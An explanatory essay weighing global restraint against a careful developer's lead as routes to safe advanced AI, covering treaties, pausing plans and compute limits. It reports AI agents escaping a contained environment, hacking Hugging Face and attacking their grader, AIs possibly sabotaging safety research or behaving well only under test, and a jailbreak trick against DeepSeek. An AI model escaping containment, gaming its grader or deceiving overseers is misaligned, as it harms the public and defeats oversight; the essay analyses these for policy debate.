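# Whether safe advanced AI needs global restraint or only a lead held by careful developers

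## The question and the terms it uses

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are building artificial intelligence that they expect to match and then surpass human experts at nearly all mental work. Many people at these companies think the technology could bring very large benefits but could also escape human control. They and outside critics disagree about how to prevent that loss of control. Some think every major developer in the world must slow down, willingly or not. Others think the most careful developers only need a lead long enough to give them time for safety work. An intermediate proposal is for one country's companies to slow down together while the country keeps its lead over foreign rivals.

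### Two claims, and how both can fail

The restraint claim holds that advanced AI will go well only under global restraint, meaning limits that bind all major developers in all major countries, by treaty or another enforced arrangement. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, take a position close to this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They think the default course of AI development is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction, and want policy research to focus on humanity's collective ability to restrict or fully halt dangerous AI work. The ability to halt is a weaker demand than a halt, and some people who would oppose stopping today still want to be able to stop later.

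The lead claim is that a big enough lead held by careful developers is sufficient for safe advanced AI. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the capability the leading developer has now. The claim has two parts: that a careful developer with enough time could make its AI safe and protect the world from less careful rivals, and that a careful developer can get and hold such a lead. If safety took three years and nobody could get more than one year ahead, a three-year lead would still be sufficient in principle, but nobody could get one, and the restraint claim could also be true.

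Both claims can also be false. Suppose a careful leader works out how to make its own AI safe, with rivals a few months behind. If the method takes few resources to use, the rivals copy it and things go well without a treaty, so global restraint was not necessary. If it takes many, rivals who are racing hard leave it out and build dangerous systems, so the lead was not enough. The *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a careful AI company, includes both cases. The plan assumes a leader 1 to 12 months ahead that is willing to slow down for several months, and its designers still call a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome. So a person can recommend using a lead well without believing that a lead is enough.

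Supporters of a national lead also often stop short of claiming that it would be enough. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they acted now, and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic called staying ahead essential, but a lead could be essential and still be far from enough to make advanced AI safe.

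### The technology and where it stands

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts four American companies at the top: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Frontier developers' main input is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides the use of compute into serving customers, making models more capable, and making them less likely to do harm. These uses compete for the same chips, so more computing for safety leaves less for the other two. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed puts half its compute into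 capability research and 5 percent into safety. Gan assumes these shares and does not take them from company accounts.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. It failed in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) described agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to break into the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

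Automated AI research is AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems. When each generation builds the next, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. They expect it to produce a takeoff, the period in which automated research carries AI from roughly human level to far above it, and eventually superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, places the start of the takeoff at the point when AI can fully automate software engineering. The group uses 18 months as a working figure for the time from then until AI beats top experts at virtually everything. Its members' median guesses for when the takeoff will start range from 2027 to 2030.

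By December 2026 this process is in its early stages. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described AI as surpassing human abilities in one domain after another. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The think tank IFP, which counts more than 1,300 signatories, describes the claim as being close to *fully* automating it, which is stronger than what the employees signed. Under either wording, people still do some of the work.

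Developers expect safety work to take time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, says this is because a developer has to know enough, before building each new generation of AI, to be confident that it will not prove catastrophic. AI systems can do much of that research faster than people, but the number of months available still matters. Amodei thinks extra time was not worth having in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, because models were too weak to show the problems that now need study. Today, Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

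Competition may not leave those months free. The employees wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies would release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A race would also take time and money away from safety research, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The proposed remedy short of a halt is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In September 2026 the heads of all four top American companies called for a slowdown, and AI stocks fell afterward. Martin thinks each of them still sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which slowing down is foolish unless the others do it too.

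### Two races

People who talk about "the race" usually confuse two contests. American companies compete with each other for customers, staff and investment, while the United States and China compete for economic and military advantage. A lead in one contest may give no advantage in the other.

In a hypothetical case, an American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. Acting alone, it can slow down by at most two months before losing its lead. If a law slowed all the American companies equally, the eight months would become available to all of them. If the company were instead a year ahead of its American rivals but only six weeks ahead of a Chinese developer, the year's lead would be of almost no use against the Chinese developer, and a domestic law would not help. Another problem for the lead claim is that the company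 in front may not be the careful one.

The pace that would suit AI companies if they had only each other to consider could be slow enough to lose the race between the United States and China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three racing companies that get through the takeoff in 18 months, which a common rule would stretch to 69. When one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. The 51-month difference comes from assumed numbers, so its exact size means little, but it is much longer than the lead of four to eight months that the AI Futures Project gives the United States over China.

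Voluntary steps have so far done little to slow either race. On September 29, 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. In the same model, the accord does not slow the company race, because each company can still choose how much of its compute goes into capability research. Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on the rate of progress, and he treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate and harder step.

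### Restraint alone and restraint together

Carlsmith sorts ways of slowing down by how many parties have to take part. Individual restraint requires only one developer and nobody else's agreement. Its two main forms are burning a lead and dropping out. Burning a lead means slowing down alone, while ahead, to do safety work without falling behind. Dropping out means slowing or stopping even though rivals will then overtake the developer. A developer might drop out because it refuses to cause a catastrophe itself, or to take some pressure off the others, and it could still publish safety research for the remaining competitors to use.

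Acting alone requires no negotiation and avoids concentrating power over the whole industry, one of Carlsmith's main worries about international schemes. But a lead lasts only a limited number of months, perhaps very few if everyone is racing, and if a developer drops out, those that continue still pose the danger.

Collective restraint means that several developers slow down because of an arrangement among themselves or a rule from outside. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation, since national governments exist partly to solve such problems. No such authority exists over countries, and Carlsmith is not sure that creating one would be wise. States would have to rely on treaties, inspectors and pressure, and they would need a way to find covert projects, meaning AI development hidden from an agreement's inspectors. But Carlsmith argues that two rivals may each prefer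 to go slowly if the other does, which would make agreement less hopeless than it looks.

The lead claim, in its company form, depends on burning a lead, while the restraint claim depends on collective restraint between countries. The middle position uses both. A government that slows all its companies imposes collective restraint at home, but if the United States did this, it would be a single competitor burning its lead over China. It would face the same limit as any company that slows down alone.

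### How much of a lead a developer can spend

A leader cannot spend every month of its lead on safety. Some of the lead drains away to rivals, and a prudent leader keeps some back. What remains is the usable lead:

*usable lead = lead − leakage − reserve*

The lead claim needs this number to be at least as large as the time that safety work requires.

Diffusion is the spread of AI capability from the leader to others through models, people, published ideas, theft or copying. Leakage is the part of the lead lost to diffusion. Capability often spreads through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so copies part of its ability. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this to American models on a large scale. Capability also spreads through open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter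 them.

In the plan that the *Distillation* summarises, the leader stops to prepare for the handoff, the point at which developers trust AI systems to carry on safety work with little human checking. The leader uses most of its lead on this preparation but keeps the rest in reserve, because the AI systems that take over will need time to proceed safely before competitors catch up.

In a hypothetical example, the leading developer is nine months ahead. A theft shortens the lead by two months, and the developer keeps three in reserve, which leaves four for safety work. That is enough if the work takes three months, but far too little if it takes a year. The same deductions take up a larger share of a smaller lead, and a five-month lead would leave no time for safety work.

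The result of the subtraction depends on how the lead is measured. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines a follower's calendar lag as the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to draw level if the leader halts, and it can be longer because a halted leader stops producing new things to copy. Gan's example has a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project, not findings, and Gan calculated that they are consistent only if the follower gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. The subtraction uses catch-up time as the lead. Catch-up estimates already allow for ordinary copying, so only extra losses, such as the theft of a finished model, should be subtracted as leakage.

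A lead measured in months is also a poor guide to how much better the leader's AI is. In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, the leader takes about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only about 3 to cover the rest. If a rival trails by exactly three months throughout, then by Gan's equations the leader is about 4 percent of the way up when the rival starts. When the leader reaches the top, the rival is halfway, so the capability gap has grown roughly twelvefold. The size of that increase depends on Gan's assumption that, for the same compute, research runs ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning, but a fixed lead in months would produce a widening capability gap in any takeoff that speeds up.

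The wider gap helps the leader because better AI can improve safety research and perhaps defences against a rival's systems. It is less clear whether the gap also makes the lead permanent. RAND modelled competing blocs of countries and found that they converge under some conditions, while under others the gap grows irreversibly. But the wider gap does not give the leader more time. A leader that stops at the end of its climb still has about three months before a rival able to repeat that climb catches up, and it must do its safety work in that time. This is partly why the plan in the *Distillation* has the leader save its pause for late in the takeoff, when its AI is good enough to get more safety research done each month.

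## The case that a careful leader's head start is enough

The claim that a lead is enough began as an argument about what one careful company could do without anyone else's agreement. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gave an early version in *Nearcast-Based Deployment Problem Analysis* (2022). He imagined a company called Magma that could build world-changing AI within a year and had six months to two years before anyone else was likely to deploy anything comparable. Magma would have to make its own AI safe, then use that AI to reduce the danger from less careful projects behind it.

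In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Karnofsky listed a successful, careful AI company as one of four things that could help, alongside alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, and better security against theft. A modestly successful careful company would earn money for safety research, develop practices that competitors could copy, and give safety-minded people experience and influence. A very successful one might get several months ahead of everyone, which "could enable huge amounts of automated alignment research". If alignment research proved too hard to automate, the company could use the same AI to produce convincing demonstrations of the danger. Karnofsky thought a big enough success could put the world in a very good position even if the other three efforts went badly.

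Karnofsky never quite called a lead sufficient, but he thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing, and that aligning the first roughly human-level systems might be easy. If so, a few extra months could make the difference, though someone who expects catastrophe by default will think them far too few. Much of the dispute over leads comes from this disagreement about how hard alignment is.

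Amodei applied the argument to countries in an early 2025 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk. If the United States is two years ahead of China, Amodei said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" making sure that American AI is safe. Amodei accepted that without such a lead, an American law that slowed development would let China jump ahead. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but speeding up uses the time that the lead was supposed to provide for safety work. Amodei therefore favoured export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, while admitting that the approach might be futile.

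In Amodei's example, the leader spends six months of a two-year lead, or a quarter of it. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, and a quarter of that would be one or two months. The national version of the argument therefore depends on making the lead much longer.

### Anthropic's proposal for 2028 and Ding's reply

Anthropic's paper of May 2026 describes how to get that bigger lead. It argues that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few advanced chips. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and as AI takes over more of the research, chips increasingly substitute for researchers. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in compute to compound. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington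 tightened its restrictions.

Anthropic says China has stayed close to the United States in AI by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models. If governments stopped all three, China might not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the alternative scenario, where they don't, Chinese models are only a few months behind, spread through the world's cheaper markets, and help the Communist Party with surveillance and cyberattacks.

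Most of the paper is about power between states, but Anthropic also raises safety concerns, citing the pressure of a close race and weaker precautions in China. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is fair evidence about misuse but much weaker evidence about who could keep control of a far more capable AI, and the agents that broke out and attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 belonged to an American company.

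Anthropic also left a gap in the argument. It said the lead would give democracies time to set rules and norms for AI, but did not propose using any of the 12 to 24 months to go slower. In Anthropic's good scenario, a small number of American developers share the frontier, so the lead would not belong to any one company. Amodei's answer in 2025 was that a single law can bind them all, and by autumn 2026 Amodei was proposing that they slow down together.

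Two weeks after the paper came out, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He accused Anthropic of treating seven assumptions as articles of faith, including that the next two years will decide the contest. Ding pointed out that Amodei had predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 in a January 2025 essay, and that the window had since moved to 2028. If AI takes a decade or more to change national power, chip controls look worse, because China has time to build its own chip industry and move its supply chains out of American reach.

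People who favour the controls agree that timing matters. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* describes an article in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue that chip policy should depend on whether AI is heading for superintelligence or a plateau. If superintelligence is achievable and China is racing for it, they would tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them. Since Ding wrote, AI has sped up the work of building its successors, which supports the shorter timeline.

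Ding's historical argument is stronger. Ding found that economies took a long time to absorb more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, and electricity took decades to change armies. China is also slow to adopt new technology, and its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. So a Chinese model as good as the best American one would not quickly give China equal power. This is a good reply to Anthropic's claim that armies could field new AI abilities within weeks, but it does little to address the worry about losing control, because an AI could escape from the company that trains it before any army or factory has adopted it.

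The most direct objection to the lead claim comes from Ding, who says in a footnote that he is not convinced a large American lead makes AI safer. The footnote cites a formal model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. When teams in the model keep their capabilities secret, adding teams makes the outcome worse at low levels of capability but better at higher levels. This result concerns the number of teams rather than the size of one team's lead, so it supports Ding only indirectly. Ding's other point is stronger. Extending the lead through tighter chip controls makes cooperation with China less likely, and the two countries might one day need that cooperation to check an agreement using devices built into chips.

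### How a developer would spend the lead

Two older plans describe what a careful company would do with its months of lead. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* in September 2024 as a personal view. Early in 2025, the safety researcher Josh Clymer wrote a plan for a responsible developer, which he also called Magma. Both plans date from when AI did much less of the research at AI companies.

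Both plans begin with racing. Clymer would have Magma build more capable AI at almost full speed until AI agents make AI software research about three times as fast, a threshold Clymer calls fairly arbitrary. Clymer reasons that, before that point, models are probably too weak to cause a catastrophe and a pause would not persuade anyone else to pause. Better models also bring money, chips and political influence. Bowman likewise says staying close to the frontier is perhaps the top priority of the early period. Meanwhile, the safety staff prepare by warning the public, learning how to get reliable research out of AI systems, and protecting the company's models from theft. That protection can take years if it needs new security features in the chips.

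Then the company stops adding capability. Choosing when to stop is difficult, and Clymer gave no firm rule for it. Each further increase in capability adds danger, and it helps safety research less once the developer can no longer trust the work of its best models. Bowman relied on tests for dangerous abilities, with a safety margin so that the company is warned before a model becomes dangerous. If a model fails the tests and the safeguards are inadequate, the company pauses until it has built better ones. A pause of unknown length could ruin a business, so Bowman wanted the company to prepare its finances and staff in advance. Bowman also expected the safety margin to become unworkable once AI was speeding up research, because almost any improvement might then require a new round of testing.

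During the pause, the developer uses chips that would have trained the next model to run copies of the current one as alignment researchers. In Clymer's illustration, AI assistance makes safety research ten times as fast for eight months, which would fit more than six years of progress into the pause. If the research went only one and a half times as fast, the same eight months would produce one year of progress. Human review could easily limit the speed-up to about that much, since people cannot check ten times as much work without relying on more AI. Because the AIs doing this research may themselves be misaligned, the developer monitors and restricts them, aiming to prevent serious harm even if they attempt it.

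Quiet sabotage is harder to stop than open misbehaviour. In a 2025 post, alignment researchers at Anthropic described two ways this stage could fail: developers may be unable to trust their best AI systems and so lose the use of their best tools, or they may trust those systems wrongly, which could let the systems spoil the safety research without anyone noticing.

Next the company tests its AI. Bowman wanted it to write a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a given AI system is safe for a given use. The evidence would come from studying the computations inside the model, from attacks on the safeguards, and from experiments with AI systems that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. A separate team would look for flaws in the argument, and the board would decide, ideally deferring to a trusted outside body. But models that can tell when they are being tested may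 behave well only during tests. According to the same Anthropic post, researchers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know they had succeeded. A leader could reach the end of its pause with an AI that passes every test and still not know whether the results are reliable.

The final step is the handoff, which Clymer would allow once the AI systems are at least as trustworthy as the human developers and the institutions that hold them to account, and at least as capable in everything that matters for safety, including judgement about how their work will affect society. For a while afterward, people might still discover a mistake and reverse it, but later they would have almost no influence. Bowman's standard was higher: the company should have completely solved the core of alignment, or something nearly as hard, before AI goes far beyond human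 ability. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied that AI systems at about the level of top experts should first have more than three years to work out what to do next. A lead long enough to meet Clymer's standard could be far too short to give those systems the time Greenblatt wants.

Clymer did not think this was the best way to build advanced AI, and called the situation horrifying even for developers who followed the plan. Clymer said Magma should always choose a long pause agreed with competitors if one looked plausible, and go ahead alone only if nobody else would stop.

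### Why rely on a leader

The lead claim is attractive because a company can act on it without permission, a treaty, inspectors, a world authority over AI or trust in rivals. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei described relations between the United States and China as a kind of Hobbesian anarchy, with no government above them to enforce a promise. He supported talks with China but guessed that treaties might make AI about 10 percent safer. He thought only very strong evidence of danger could persuade two competing superpowers to hold back, and nobody had such evidence in early 2025.

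Even a careful company that never gets ahead can do some good by publishing safety methods and showing that precautions are practical. By contrast, a treaty that only some countries join may achieve little if the others keep racing. Karnofsky added that refusing to take part achieves little when most people building AI are not worried about its dangers, because they will carry on. A careful company can also limit how much it speeds up the race by never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already have.

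These arguments are strongest if agreement is out of reach, which is a prediction. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supported Amodei on chip controls but objected to a commitment to race that ruled out almost any measure requiring sacrifice. In his essay, Amodei also warned against mistaking loose theoretical arguments about misaligned AI for proof. The same caution should apply to forecasts about what governments would agree to after a frightening accident. Amodei's position has since moved. In June 2026 he called for binding regulation and wrote that the milder measures Anthropic had backed, such as transparency laws and chip controls, were not enough.

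Relying on a careful developer's lead requires trusting that developer. Karnofsky warned that an AI company can do almost unlimited harm, and saw no failsafe way for outsiders to judge its leadership. Until AI is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, executives can argue that they must race today to have influence later, and developers have weakened safety pledges before. Karnofsky also disclosed a conflict of interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president, who owned large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei runs Anthropic and Bowman works there. Their arguments may still be right, but Anthropic would benefit if others accepted them.

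### When the rivals catch up

Suppose the leader stops in time, aligns its AI and is right that it has succeeded. Its rivals keep working, and some months later one of them reaches the point where the leader stopped. If that rival skips the safety work, the world faces the danger that the pause was meant to avoid, because so far the leader has made only its own AI safe.

Unless its alignment methods are easy enough for rivals to copy, the leader has to deal with those rivals. People who think a lead is enough have suggested defending against a rival's AI, bargaining for an agreement, or stopping the rival altogether.

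#### Defending with aligned AI

The leader could use its aligned AI to make the world harder to attack by repairing software, searching the internet for rogue AI agents, and developing protection against new weapons. This work has begun on a small scale. In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. With access to it, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Karnofsky hoped that the advantage would compound as people trusted the safe systems, gave them more resources and used them to build better ones, so that safe systems would always outnumber dangerous ones.

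For this to work, defence must be roughly as easy as attack. Amodei conceded in the January essay that it might not be, since a few misaligned AI systems could exploit technologies that favour the attacker. Ding is more hopeful about computer security, and noted that many of Firefox's systems were already fairly well protected. But the slow adoption described in Ding's history would hurt defenders. Hospitals, power companies and governments could all take years to install the new protections, while an attacker needs to find only a few that have not.

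The need for defence also puts the leader back in the race. Clymer thought that protecting against extremely dangerous AI would probably require similarly powerful AI. The leader therefore has to keep building more capable systems after a pause, and make each one safe before a rival produces its equal. One successful pause gives it time for only one round of safety work, and if alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable, later rounds may need more time than the first.

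#### Bargaining from strength

Alternatively, the leader could use the months it is ahead to negotiate limits that bind everyone. Anthropic expects a large American lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance. The leader could offer its rivals safety methods, a share of the economic benefits or access to its systems. It could also show them evidence of danger that can be seen only in the most advanced models.

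A rival will accept a deal only if it expects to do worse by refusing, and that depends on how long it thinks the lead will last. A rival that expects to catch up within a few months can wait and negotiate as an equal, while one that expects never to catch up has more reason to accept but also more reason to be afraid.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the fear that American AI is about to threaten other countries' survival. Governments that believed this, even wrongly, might attack first to prevent it, despite some risk of nuclear war. A private company's lead could also provoke this fear. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

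The United States could promise never to use its advantage in that way, but Patell and Guest give two reasons why rivals might not believe it. A penalty large enough to make the country keep its promise today could look trivial beside what it might gain by breaking it once it was far more powerful. And a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes those already there. Patell and Guest think promises become more useful when rivals are unsure whether AI could give anyone such dominance, because reassurance then only has to lower their fear below the point at which they would start a war.

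If the leader uses its months of lead time to bargain for a treaty and succeeds, the result is global restraint, which still requires the inspectors and enforcement that a lead was supposed to make unnecessary. Anyone who relies on bargaining is therefore defending a lead as a way to reach an agreement.

#### Stopping everyone else

The remaining possibility is that the leader becomes strong enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. In the 2022 analysis, Karnofsky considered this a drastic measure for emergencies. Governments would suppress dangerous projects around the world with threats of military force or with cyberattacks, perhaps on the recommendation of an international agency. Advanced AI might help with better surveillance and weapons. In the *Playbook*, Karnofsky suggested that the United States could impose safety standards on other countries in a similar way, starting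 with threats of sanctions. Amodei's January essay describes a milder version, in which a coalition of democracies with the strongest AI defends itself against autocracies and also contains them.

This would deal with the rival most completely, but it also rests on the most assumptions. The leader would have to turn its advantage in AI into a military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, because the leader would need to keep its losses from retaliation bearable, and several difficult technical conditions would all have to hold. If the leader tried and failed, its rivals would have a strong reason to strike while they still could.

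If it succeeded, a single company or government could overrule everyone else. Karnofsky expected that some people and governments would use advanced technology to seize power and perhaps make a bad world permanent. Clymer considered a takeover by people as catastrophic as a takeover by AI. Amodei worried that a handful of people could control an army of drones without needing anyone else's cooperation, and thought AI companies needed close watching too. Bowman hoped to pass the biggest decisions to institutions with democratic legitimacy, some of which do not exist yet. A leader would have to build or strengthen these institutions before it held such power, while it was also busy with safety work. One reason to choose the lead claim is to avoid creating a central authority over AI, but this version creates one without the consent of the countries under it.

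Karnofsky also worried that, just before that point, a leader might convince itself that releasing an AI of doubtful safety was safer than letting a rival release a worse one. He thought this could conceivably be right as a last resort but wanted a very high bar for it, because whoever makes the decision will tend to believe that the world is better off if they go first.

If a leader cannot do any of these things, Clymer's advice depends on whether competitors are likely to overtake it decisively. If they are unlikely to, the leader should continue and let its AI systems take over the research. If they probably will, it should stop competing, give its chips and staff to safety work, and press governments to intervene while people still pay attention to it. Clymer thought officials would find the warning more believable from a company that had stopped competing.

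## The case that all major developers must be held back

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to stop all developers, and have drafted a treaty to do so. The AI Futures Project would instead let AI advance slowly under a limit that all countries share. Both proposals depend on the claim that no lead is long enough to make superintelligence safe.

### The argument step by step

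Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue for a treaty roughly as follows:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone is in danger, including people in countries that had no part in it.
2. Making superintelligence safe will take more years than any developer or country can get ahead.
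3. A leader that stops for safety cannot prevent its rivals from carrying on.
4. So somebody will build a dangerous superintelligence unless limits bind every developer able to do it.

The danger comes from how companies make AI. They train a model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals by hand. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to know how the model would act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. They don't claim that catastrophe is certain, but they say governments demand precautions against far smaller risks from nuclear power.

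If superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone, nearly any treaty would be an improvement. If the chance is 10 percent, the treaty's own dangers matter more, and so does anything a careful leader could do to lower the risk. Someone could find that risk intolerable and still think a careful leader would reduce it more than a weak treaty would.

People who expect alignment to be easy reject the claim that superintelligence endangers everyone, as do those who, like Karnofsky in his more hopeful moments, expect safe AI systems to outnumber and contain the dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks will continue to take fewer resources than the defence against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect a period when AI can attack systems that are not yet protected.

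Supporters of a careful leader disagree with MIRI about whether a lead would leave enough time for safety research. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, they might get a couple of years. Clymer and Karnofsky think months could be enough, because AI could do years of safety research in that time. Scher and colleagues answer that the first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem, while better ones would be more dangerous to build. They also doubt that developers could get honest work out of those systems. They concede that the plan might work if companies became much more cautious, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

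Supporters of an American race to dominance think a leader can stop its rivals, because they expect superintelligence to give the United States enough power to control AI development everywhere. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its strategic research replies that the AI would soon hold that power instead of the country that built it. That reply works only if the winner has failed to align its AI. Someone who thinks alignment takes six months can therefore reject both the claim that a lead gives too little time for alignment and the claim that a leader cannot stop its rivals.

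A reader can also accept every step and still oppose a treaty, because the conclusion is that global restraint is necessary, not that it is possible. When Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable in January 2026, he was denying that it was possible. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist yet, but they expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. That forecast about politicians is much harder to support than their claims about AI.

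Many people have endorsed a ban without committing to MIRI's reasons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The demand is one sentence long and doesn't mention inspectors, penalties or who would decide that scientists had agreed. The list of signatories is good evidence that the worry crosses party lines, but signing did not commit anyone to a particular treaty.

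### Four scenarios compared

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compared a halt with three alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In the scenario they favour, countries build an "off switch" (the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere) and later use it. In the US national project scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In the light-touch scenario, governments leave most decisions to the companies, much as they did in 2025. In the threat of sabotage scenario, countries keep AI weak by attacking, or threatening to attack, any project that gets too far.

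| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means the world gets stuck with bad values or rulers, as in a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, not results from a model or survey. They rate loss of control as less likely under sabotage than in a race, but sabotage works only while countries can see into and reach each other's projects. Countries that had given up on military dominance might also keep building dangerous AI to make money.

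The table is stronger evidence against racing than against having a lead. Barnett and Scher define the national project as a race, which largely explains its high rating for loss-of-control risk. The table has no separate row for Amodei's 2025 suggestion that the United States get two years ahead and spend six months of that lead on safety. That plan would probably carry less risk of loss of control than a race, but it would do little to reduce the danger of war.

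MIRI says in its summary that a halt after a successful national project would leave one country with an overwhelming advantage. It thinks this makes permanent authoritarian rule more likely than if countries build the off switch together from the start, which counts against the plan to win first and bargain afterward. But MIRI does allow for a short American pause to get others to join, if rivals' AI is not yet a threat.

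An off switch would also help governments deal with terrorism and other misuse, though building it could take years. MIRI thinks a frightening accident might persuade governments to use it, but warns that a catastrophe could come without one first.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published a fifteen-article draft agreement in November 2025. Its members would promise not to build superintelligence, defined for legal purposes as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how close AI can safely get to that point, members would also promise to forbid work that materially advances toward it. The draft borrows heavily from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty did not keep India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think the world could not survive even one such failure with superintelligence.

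#### Limits on training and research

The draft treaty bans new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check the code against a list of permitted methods. The treaty's technical staff can order a pause if a model in training shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² need no permission. People can keep using existing models but may not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

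These limits are low. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and roughly two years to reach the banned level. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the banned amount of computing to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

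A limit on computing would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a training run within the limit could match one about 80 times larger today. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

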